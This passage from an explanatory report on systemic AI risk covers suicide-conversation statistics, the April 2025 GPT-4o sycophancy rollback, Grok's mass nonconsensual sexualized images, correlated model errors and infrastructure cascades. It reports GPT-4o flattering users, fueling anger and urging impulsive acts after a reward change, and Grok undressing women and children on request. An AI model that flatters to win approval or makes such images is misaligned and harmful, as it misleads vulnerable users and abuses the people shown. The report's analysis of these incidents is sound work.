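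After release, the cases may be just as hard to spot. Spread evenly over the world's countries, 1,200 cases a week would be about six per country. A national health service is unlikely to notice six extra cases unless they are very unusual, but the company that hosts the model might see a pattern in its records.

The calculation assumes that the fault affects users independently and at a steady rate. If a particular news story triggers it, a year's worth of cases could occur in one afternoon. The calculation also leaves out severity.

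### What OpenAI's estimate of suicidal conversations measures

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society multiplied this by 800 million users to get 1.2 million people a week. The total shows that a small share of a very large user base can be a large number of people, but it does not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

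The estimate describes only what users write. Some people in any large population are thinking about suicide, and some of them will tell a chatbot, whatever effect it has on them. To measure harm, researchers would have to know what would have happened to these people without the chatbot. ChatGPT may have harmed some of them, as one family alleges in the case of a teenager who took his own life. It may also have persuaded others to call a helpline.

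The detection system makes mistakes too, and OpenAI warns that false positives are hard to avoid when what it looks for is so rare. In an invented example, 100 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide. The system catches 80 of them but also wrongly flags 70 of the other 99,900, an error rate of only 0.07%. Nearly half of the 150 people flagged, who make up 0.15% of users, are therefore false alarms, and the system misses 20 people who are in danger.

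The 0.15% figure also doesn't measure how ChatGPT responded. OpenAI tested that separately on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and an automated grader judged that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI picked these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9%. Applying the 9% to all 1.2 million people would give more than 100,000 bad responses a week, which is probably too high. How much lower the real rate is remains unclear, because OpenAI estimates that the rate of undesired responses in real traffic fell by 65% but doesn't give the rate itself.

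The standard for a good response is somewhat uncertain, because clinicians who rated the model's answers in mental health conversations agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. All of these figures come from the company that makes the model.

Because OpenAI controls the service, it might get a better test of harm by introducing a new safeguard for a randomly chosen half of its users first and comparing what happens to the two groups. However, it would need strong privacy protections and some way to learn about events outside the chat.

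### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT for most users in early 2025. That April, an OpenAI update made it *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing users. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in some detail how this happened.

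OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score its responses. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

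The results of the standard tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But a test of whether people like a model tends to favor one that flatters them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the update.

Events then moved quickly:

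- **Thursday, 24 April:** OpenAI began to release the update, and finished on Friday.
- **Sunday, 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, the company concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, to reduce the problem.
- **Monday, 28 April:** OpenAI started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
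- **Tuesday, 29 April:** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the restoration was complete for free users and that paying users would follow later that day, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported.

A faulty update took about a day to reach a service's 500 million weekly users, and removing it took about as long. Users did not have to install anything. If OpenAI had published the model's weights and thousands of companies had built products on them, some of those products might still flatter their users.

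OpenAI undid the update quickly partly because the fault was so common. Flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, and users complained within days. A fault that affected one user in a million would probably have gone unnoticed that weekend.

The harm is much less clear than the timeline. OpenAI acknowledged risks to mental health and risks of emotional over-reliance or risky behavior, but in its account it didn't estimate how many people acted on bad advice in those few days. The company has since said it will treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

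### The Grok images of early 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button for editing images, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. People could also reply to a photograph on X and ask Grok's account to change it. Many asked it to undress the women and children in the pictures, and the account posted the results publicly.

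On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, a fourteenfold increase.

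The Times, the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and AI Forensics tried to measure how much of this material was sexual. AI Forensics' results appear in Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

| | What it looked for | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 31 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million |
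| CCDH, 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of men, women or children | About 65% | About 3 million |
| AI Forensics, 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53% | None given |

The shares differ largely because they cover different categories and dates. CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its total includes pictures that are legal and were not made against anyone's wishes. None of the three figures is a count of victims, since one person may appear in many images.

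CCDH also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualized images of children. It found 101 in a random sample of 20,000 images, and The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) puts the total number of images in the period at 4.6 million. Scaling up gives 101/20,000 × 4.6 million, or about 23,200. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the estimate as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the sample doesn't support that figure as a minimum, and the description assumes that every image meets a legal definition.

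Software for making fake nudes already existed. Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted about 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos and still images aren't directly comparable, but Grok's account produced far more material in days, because X had given the tool to its existing users and published the output automatically.

xAI hosted Grok, so it had the same kind of control that OpenAI had over GPT-4o. It used that control more slowly and only in part. On 8 January, X limited image creation by the Grok account to paying users, though The Star reported that people without a subscription could still edit images. By 15 January, X said that it had stopped the account from making intimate images of people. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece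 swimsuits, and that Grok's separate app and website still made sexual images in private.

Changing Grok also did not remove the pictures it had already made. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some images could still be opened by direct link after X had removed the posts. Anyone who had saved a picture could keep it or post it elsewhere, much as people can keep downloaded weights.

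Governments responded in quite different ways:

- **Indonesia and Malaysia** announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. Malaysia also opened an investigation, as did **India** and the **United States**.
- **The United Kingdom's** communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The law allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases a court can order internet providers to block a site. By 14 October, as Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records, it had narrowed the case to illegal content and had not yet reached even a provisional finding. The investigation covers X but not the separate Grok service, because British law does not cover images made that way, according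 to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.
- **The European Union** opened its own case on 26 January, announced in the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It asks whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network. EU lawmakers also used a revision of the AI Act to ban AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports.

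The surge of images had largely subsided before any of the formal cases produced a result. X's own restrictions reduced it, probably with some help from public anger and the threat of penalties. Central control made a quick fix possible both here and in OpenAI's case, but someone at the company had to want the fix, and Musk had helped popularize the feature.

### Many harms and one catastrophe

Neither case comes close to the thresholds for catastrophe described earlier, except perhaps some of the vaguer ones about intangible harm. The Grok images hurt a great many people, and each of them could suffer badly, but the images didn't stop hospitals, power grids or courts from working.

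Even if the one-in-a-million fault killed all 1,200 people it affected each week, it would take about 16 years to reach the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths. It would be a terrible public health problem long before then, but the host would have years to find and remove it. A million deaths in a single week would leave no time for that, and could overwhelm the services people need to recover.

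Wide use can also contribute to a catastrophe by giving a capable tool to the very few people who would use it for mass harm. If one user in 100 million had the intention and the skill, a service with 1.2 billion users would have 12 such people, and one might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The host of a model can look for them and close their accounts, although it may miss some. If they have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take away their access.

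## Why separate AI systems can fail at the same time

Suppose 1,000 institutions each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure this year. On average, 10 will fail. If the failures are independent, the actual number will almost always be close to 10. If all 1,000 rely on one system and a single fault would make them all fail, the average is still 10, but there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all of them do.

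Correlation is 0 when failures are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide, and most real cases fall in between. The middle column below shows a case where a shared fault has a 0.1% chance of hitting every institution at once, and each institution otherwise has a 0.9% chance of failing for its own reasons.

| | Independent | Partly shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two institutions | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
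| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 31 | 99 |
| Chance that more than 30 fail | Under 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 0.1% | 1% |

The institutions in this example fail together because they have something in common. They may all use the same model, or different models trained on overlapping web data. In a cascade, by contrast, one institution's failure causes another's.

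### How much another system adds

People often ask for a second opinion in the hope that two advisers will make different mistakes. The value of a second opinion can be calculated. Let each of *n* systems make errors with variance *s²* (the square of the standard deviation), and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the sum of the errors is *n* terms of *s²* plus *n(n − 1)* terms of *rs²*. Dividing by *n²* gives the variance of the average:

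(s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent errors this is *s²/n*, so adding systems keeps improving the average. With *r* = 1 it stays at *s²* however many systems there are. The effective number of independent sources is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This can never exceed 1/*r*. If *r* is 0.5, a thousand systems are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

The formula leaves out any bias the systems share. If every system overestimates by 10 percentage points, so does their average, and *r* doesn't reflect this because it only measures how errors vary around their mean.

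The correlation between pairs of systems doesn't determine the chance of total failure either. In the middle column above, a correlation of 0.1 comes with a one-in-a-thousand chance of total failure. If the same correlation came from a failure rate that drifted gradually from year to year, that chance could be practically zero.

### How a more accurate tool can leave everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without a shock. People usually worry about it because of rare shocks, like a disease that wipes out a region's only crop.

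In one model of hiring, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that both can use. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the evaluators make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

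In an invented example, three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. The evaluators rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings in which each swap of adjacent candidates away from the true order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for an evaluator and by 0.46 for the algorithm.) The table gives the average value of the candidate a firm hires.

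| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each firm's hire averages 61.8, less than the 62.1 it would average if neither used it.

The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. If both firms use the same algorithm, the second has to take the runner-up because the first has already hired the top-ranked candidate. If the second firm used its own evaluator instead, it would get a fresh assessment of the remaining candidates. A rival that ranks candidates more accurately is also more likely to have hired the best one already.

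Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two competing firms can both choose the same hiring algorithm even though both would be better off without it. The proof requires two fairly mild conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking must be better on average than that ranking's second choice. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival is less accurate. The proof starts with an algorithm only as accurate as the human evaluators and improves it until a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well with either method. At that point, the firm would still be better off if its rival went back to a human evaluator. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms will choose it, although both would do better if they used human evaluators.

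The loss can be quite small, about half a percent in the example. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a bound on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. It is still unknown how large the loss can get in other models of monoculture.

### How often different models make the same mistake

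The theory assumes that everyone uses the same algorithm. In practice, firms can choose among many models, which would make simultaneous failures less likely if the models made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using two public collections of multiple-choice test results, one from Stanford's HELM project and one from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

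| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both models were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for shared company and design. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

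Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. In the first simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would have had no interviews. When the firms used different language models, about 20% had none. If every firm had used the same model and the same ranking, 75% would have had none. Not all of these rejections are errors, since some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

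A second simulation let firms make offers until they had filled their places, and the results were more mixed. When all firms used the same model, they were less likely to hire the applicants people had rated best. But the firms did best with the latest model from each developer, even though those models were more alike than models picked at random, so the models' accuracy mattered more than their diversity. Applicants who got jobs were also more likely to get one they preferred when all firms used one model, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

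### The forecasting study

The answers to the multiple-choice tests might already be in the training data. Forecasting is also closer than these tests to the decisions that banks and governments make. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All of the questions had already been resolved, so some of their answers may have been in the training data too.

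The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions that looked most likely to have leaked. By the formula above, the three models count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent sources. The paper gives 1.3, which is the formula's result for an unlimited number of such models. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points.

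However, the correlation probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Two perfect forecasters predicting coin tosses would both say 50%, so their "errors" would always be identical even though neither had made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 must therefore reflect events that nobody could have predicted. Spiro notes that correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from other research. Comparing the models with individual people on the same questions would be more informative.

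Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' biases. For 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, he measured how far the Metaculus community's forecast moved toward the models' forecasts. It did move toward them, but this could be explained by its movement toward the correct answer. After allowing for that, the community closed an estimated 2.3% of the gap between its forecast and the models', with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%.

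This result can't rule out much. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would detect it only about 23% of the time. Spiro thinks about 500 questions would be needed. The models in the study were also newer than any that forecasters could have consulted in early 2023. Metaculus attracts unusually skilled forecasters, whose collective forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models'. Less experienced people may be more willing to accept what a chatbot tells them.

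In a third test, Spiro compared biases by subject. Before ChatGPT was released, the human forecasters tended to overestimate in roughly the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. The resemblance disappeared afterwards. Neither result is reliable, because there were only five subjects, but the pattern is consistent with models having learned these biases from people's writing. If they did, a model would confirm a person's existing mistake more often than it introduced a new one.

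### Results from newer models

The models in the forecasting study are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models as judges, which choose the better of two answers. Developers use such judges to train and check other models, and sometimes use several in the hope that one will notice what another missed.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each agreed with the reference labels on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Ten judges made from five small open-weight models, each given two prompts, were much less accurate, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.21.

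Other results from 2026 vary considerably. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models estimating quantities. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 among the weaker models over 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, which performed best. That goes against the pattern of better models making more similar mistakes.

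| Source | Systems | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 models, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier judges | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 open-weight judges | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 15 small models, estimating | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| *Response drift* | Claude and Gemini, 62 tasks | 0.12 | 1.8 |

A high effective number doesn't guarantee good decisions. Hossain and colleagues found that adding small open-weight judges to a group of six frontier judges raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on their own.

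Wrong labels could also explain part of the correlation between accurate judges' errors. Suppose 4% of the reference labels are wrong and each judge makes independent mistakes on another 4% of pairs. The judges would then appear about 92% accurate, and their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.46, because nearly all of them would be marked wrong whenever the label was wrong. The researchers found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation for the ten open-weight judges. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels would affect their correlation much less.

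### When every model is wrong

Pairwise correlations can't tell us how often *all* the available models fail, which is the figure that matters most to someone hoping to switch to another model in an emergency. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses a simple formula to show why. Some questions defeat every model, with probability *p*. On the others, each of *m* models errs independently with probability *a*. The chance that all of them are wrong is

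p + (1 − p)a^m

Adding models shrinks the second term toward zero but does not change *p*. With *p* = 1% and *a* = 10%, the chance that all of them fail is about 1.1% for three models and 1% for a hundred.

Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems called MATH-500. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on only 2.1% of them.

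Some of those 17 failures may be errors by Chen's automatic grader. The best model in the group solved only 83.6% of the problems, whereas DeepSeek reported 97.3% for its R1 model in January 2025, and Chen had already replaced an earlier grader that rejected correct answers. The question format also had a large effect. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the models never all failed the same multiple-choice question, but when Chen removed the answer options, they all failed 10 of 79. This is partly because, when dozens of models guess among four options, at least one is almost certain to be right. The open format is probably the better guide to real work, which seldom comes with a list of possible answers.

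### Whether agreement on errors shows a shared flaw

Two students may both fail the hardest question in an exam because it is hard, not because one copied from the other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that studies of AI models often neglect this explanation for shared failures. Two of them have worked in the field they criticize. Garg worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan helped develop the hiring theory.

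Two models can often fail on the same questions simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model gets 95% of easy questions right and 45% of hard ones, half the questions are hard, and the models make their mistakes independently on each question. Each model is wrong 30% of the time overall. Both are wrong on 0.25% of easy questions and 30.25% of hard ones, which averages about 15%. Someone who ignored difficulty would expect only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and might conclude that the models share a weakness.

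Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the HELM and Hugging Face data with a method psychologists use for exams. They estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty, predicted how often each model should be right, and checked for any remaining correlation. Once they accounted for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

This doesn't mean the models are independent, because the method learns which questions are hard from the models' own mistakes. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When the researchers analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the excess correlation almost vanished. It came back when they added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of agreement.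 They conclude that the HELM data can't settle the matter, but that the Hugging Face data do contain some monoculture, because models from the same families and contributors cluster together in a way that subject specialties don't explain.

Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, and the correlation among frontier judges on their main test hardly changed (0.465 before, 0.467 after). However, they measured difficulty by how the small open-weight judges performed, and those judges' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the frontier judges' errors. How hard a question is for one group barely predicts how hard it is for the other, so the adjustment couldn't have changed much.

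Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline than Kim and colleagues. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question attracts the same wrong answer. Some agreement beyond this baseline remained. They also used file compression to measure how similarly the models write. If a program can shrink two models' answers much further together than separately, the answers share patterns. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The similarity measure came from open-ended writing and the errors from ten unrelated tests, so a buyer might be able to use the measure to choose a backup model that makes fewer of the same errors.

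The right baseline depends on the question. A hospital choosing a backup model needs to know whether it will catch the first model's mistakes. It makes no difference to the patient whether both models failed because they shared training or because the case was hard. To judge whether AI has increased the risk, the hospital should compare the models with the doctors who did the work before. If 1,000 doctors would have missed the same diagnosis, the AI hasn't made that failure more correlated.

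All of these studies also give every model the same questions, whereas institutions have different customers and face different problems on different days. Two banks' models might both misread an unusual contract, but if one bank sees such a contract in March and the other in October, the first may have time to warn the second. A thousand institutions would fail together only if something like a market crash or a faulty update to a shared model put them all in a similar situation at once. The studies provide little evidence about how often that happens.

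### Training models to fail differently

If shared errors come partly from shared training, developers might be able to train models that are less likely to fail together. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, work out when this is possible for models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They ask how likely it is that *k* models all wrongly reject the same person.

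Ideally, each model would be trained on its own independent data. Then, if each model has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a person, the chance that three models all do so is 0.1^3, or one in a thousand. But usually there is only one set of data, and the way to prevent shared errors then depends on why a model wrongly rejects that person.

Sometimes the mistake comes from chance events during training, such as the random numbers an algorithm starts with. Retraining on the same data with new random numbers can then help. The researchers prove this for algorithms that are *pointwise replicable*, meaning that with the same random numbers but a fresh set of data, the algorithm usually makes the same decision about a given person. If *q* is the chance that one model gets the person wrong and *d* is the chance that the decision changes with fresh data, then for most sets of data the chance that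 all *k* models fail is at most

(2q + √d)^k

For *q* = 10%, *d* = 1% and three models, this is 0.3^3, or 2.7%. That is worse than the ideal of 0.1% but better than the 10% for a single model. The guarantee can fail for a fraction √*d* of data sets, which is 10% here.

A thousand models trained on the same sample may all reject the same qualified applicants if the sample includes nobody like them. Retraining on that sample will not help. If a group makes up 0.1% of applicants, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing it entirely. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 people and about 0.1% with 7,000.

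Replicable algorithms need a lot of data, so the researchers think it is usually more efficient to split the data and train each model on a separate part. This would be hard to apply to general-purpose models, because the theory doesn't cover models that write text, and training each model on only a fraction of the web would probably make it worse. A company also has little reason to accept lower accuracy so that its mistakes differ from a competitor's, since most of the benefit would go to other people.

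### Why insurers worry about losses that come together

Insurance depends on failures being mostly independent. Suppose an insurer covers the 1,000 institutions from the start of this section, and each failure costs $10 million. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If failures are independent, $200 million will cover the claims in all but about one year in 600. With one fully shared cause, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Adding customers makes the insurer safer if failures are independent, but if they share a cause, it only increases the loss in the bad year.

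Insurers call this problem *accumulation*, and it can make them more comfortable with one very large claim than with many smaller ones. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company that had used a faulty AI agent. He said it could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

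The newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities linked to AI. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026.

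These filings aren't evidence that a huge correlated loss is likely. A filing allows an insurer to exclude a risk but doesn't require it to, and an insurer may exclude a risk simply because it has too little past data to price it. In 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London instead began to cover losses from malfunctioning AI tools through a company called Armilla.

An exclusion also doesn't prevent the loss. It leaves the cost with the companies that use AI, or with the people they harm if those companies can't pay. Insurers that offer cover have a reason to ask which model each customer uses and what its backup is, and could charge more when too many customers depend on the same model. The correlations measured so far would be a poor basis for those prices, because they come from test questions rather than insurance claims.

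## How failures pass through shared infrastructure and finance

A cascade can start with a single company. If a payment company's computers stop, a supermarket can't take cards, so it can't pay its bakery that evening, and the bakery can't pay its own staff. Someone can sometimes stop the cascade partway, for example by lending the bakery money. But a loan doesn't fix the problem when a thousand institutions have installed the same faulty model.

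### A simple model of a cascade

Suppose *m* other parts depend on each part of a system, and each of these dependents fails with probability *q* when the part it relies on fails. One initial failure then causes *mq* further failures on average, those cause (*mq*)² more, and so on. As long as *mq* is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + mq + (mq)² + … = 1 / (1 − mq)

With four dependents for each part, the results are:

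| Chance that a dependent fails (q) | mq | Expected total failures | Chance that the first failure causes no others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.7 | 66% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 | 41% |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 25 | 33% |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | No finite average | 24% |

A small increase in *q*, from 0.20 to 0.24, raises the expected total from 5 to 25. In the last row, about 60% of cascades die out and the other 40% would go on forever in an unlimited network.

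Incidents vary widely around the average of 25. A third of initial failures still cause no others, and the standard deviation is about 107, so most incidents are small and a few are very large. A network close to the dangerous point can therefore have a fairly reassuring record.

A shared fault makes a cascade larger by starting it in many places. If the fault knocks out 100 parts at once and *q* is 0.20, the expected total is 500 failed parts, provided their dependents don't overlap.

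In real networks they overlap, and the networks are finite, so the formula overestimates very large cascades. It also gives every part the same number of dependents, when a cloud company may have millions and a corner shop none. It leaves out repairs and treats all failures as equally serious, even though a stopped ventilator does more harm than a stopped vending machine. The model can show why cascades may grow suddenly, but it can't forecast one without good measurements of *m* and *q* for AI services.

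### What AI services depend on

A bank that uses generative AI relies on five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the software that people use. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, describes these layers in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The table covers the four that have to work, or be replaceable, for a service to keep running. The worldwide figures come from the research firms TrendForce and Synergy, and the British ones from a 2024 survey of financial firms that the board cites.

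| Layer | Concentration |
|---|---|
| Chips | The most concentrated layer, according to the board; one Taiwanese company, TSMC, had about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025 |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a little over 60% of the world market in late 2025; the top three providers had about three-quarters of use among British financial firms |
| Models | The top three made up 44% of the providers that British financial firms named, up from 18% in 2022 |
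| Software | Varies by application |

Failures at dominant suppliers take effect at different speeds. If TSMC's factories stopped, the chips already in data centers would keep working and the shortage would build over months, whereas a cloud failure can stop a service within seconds.

The layers also overlap. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells software built on them, so a customer who buys all of these from Google has one supplier across four layers of the table. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while customers know the use but may not know the weaknesses. Nobody has a complete picture of the chain. A bank may not know which suppliers it shares with its rivals, or even that two products it bought from different vendors send their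 requests to the same model.

Concentration is dangerous only if people depend on the service. In the British survey, outside companies supplied 33% of the AI uses that firms reported, up from 17% in 2022. But firms rated only about 16% of these external uses as highly material, so roughly 5% of all reported uses were both external and highly important. The firms made these ratings themselves, two years ago.

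### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a defective file to computers running its Falcon software on Windows. The file caused an error that crashed the whole computer. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US Congress, cites Microsoft's estimate that the file affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

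That small share had large effects because of who owned the machines. Microsoft said that the companies using CrowdStrike run many critical services, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*. CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. The failure disrupted airlines, banks, shops and emergency services in many countries. The damage depended more on who used CrowdStrike than on where they were. China, for example, had little disruption because few organizations there used the software.

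CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update in under 80 minutes. The update had installed automatically, but computers that kept crashing often couldn't download the repair, so technicians had to fix many machines one at a time.

The computers crashed from a common cause, but much of the later disruption cascaded from those crashes. Five American airlines grounded flights, but their vulnerability to the fault varied widely. Most had recovered after the weekend, while Delta still canceled at least 700 flights on Monday, about two-thirds of all cancellations worldwide that day, because its system for assigning crews had fallen too far behind. Delta eventually canceled more than 7,000 flights, which affected about 1.3 million passengers.

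*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet measurements to detect downtime in nearly 1,100 services at 759 American hospitals. More than half of those services were nonclinical or impossible to categorize, and the study did not measure injuries to patients.

Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion. That is above the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of catastrophe, although the statute wouldn't cover this event because no AI model caused it. It is about half the $10 billion that Bostrom and Cirkovic consider too small to count as a global catastrophe.

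### Three cloud outages in late 2025

Within a month, three of the companies that much of the internet relies on had serious failures.

| | Amazon Web Services | Microsoft Azure | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 20 October | 29 October | 18 November |
| First fault | Two automated programs left an address record blank | Faulty configuration change | Oversized file crashed software that routes traffic |
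| Approximate duration | 15 hours | 8 hours | 6 hours, with the worst over in about 3 |
| Services disrupted | Lloyds Bank, Snapchat, Perplexity | Alaska Airlines, Heathrow Airport's website | X, ChatGPT, Claude |

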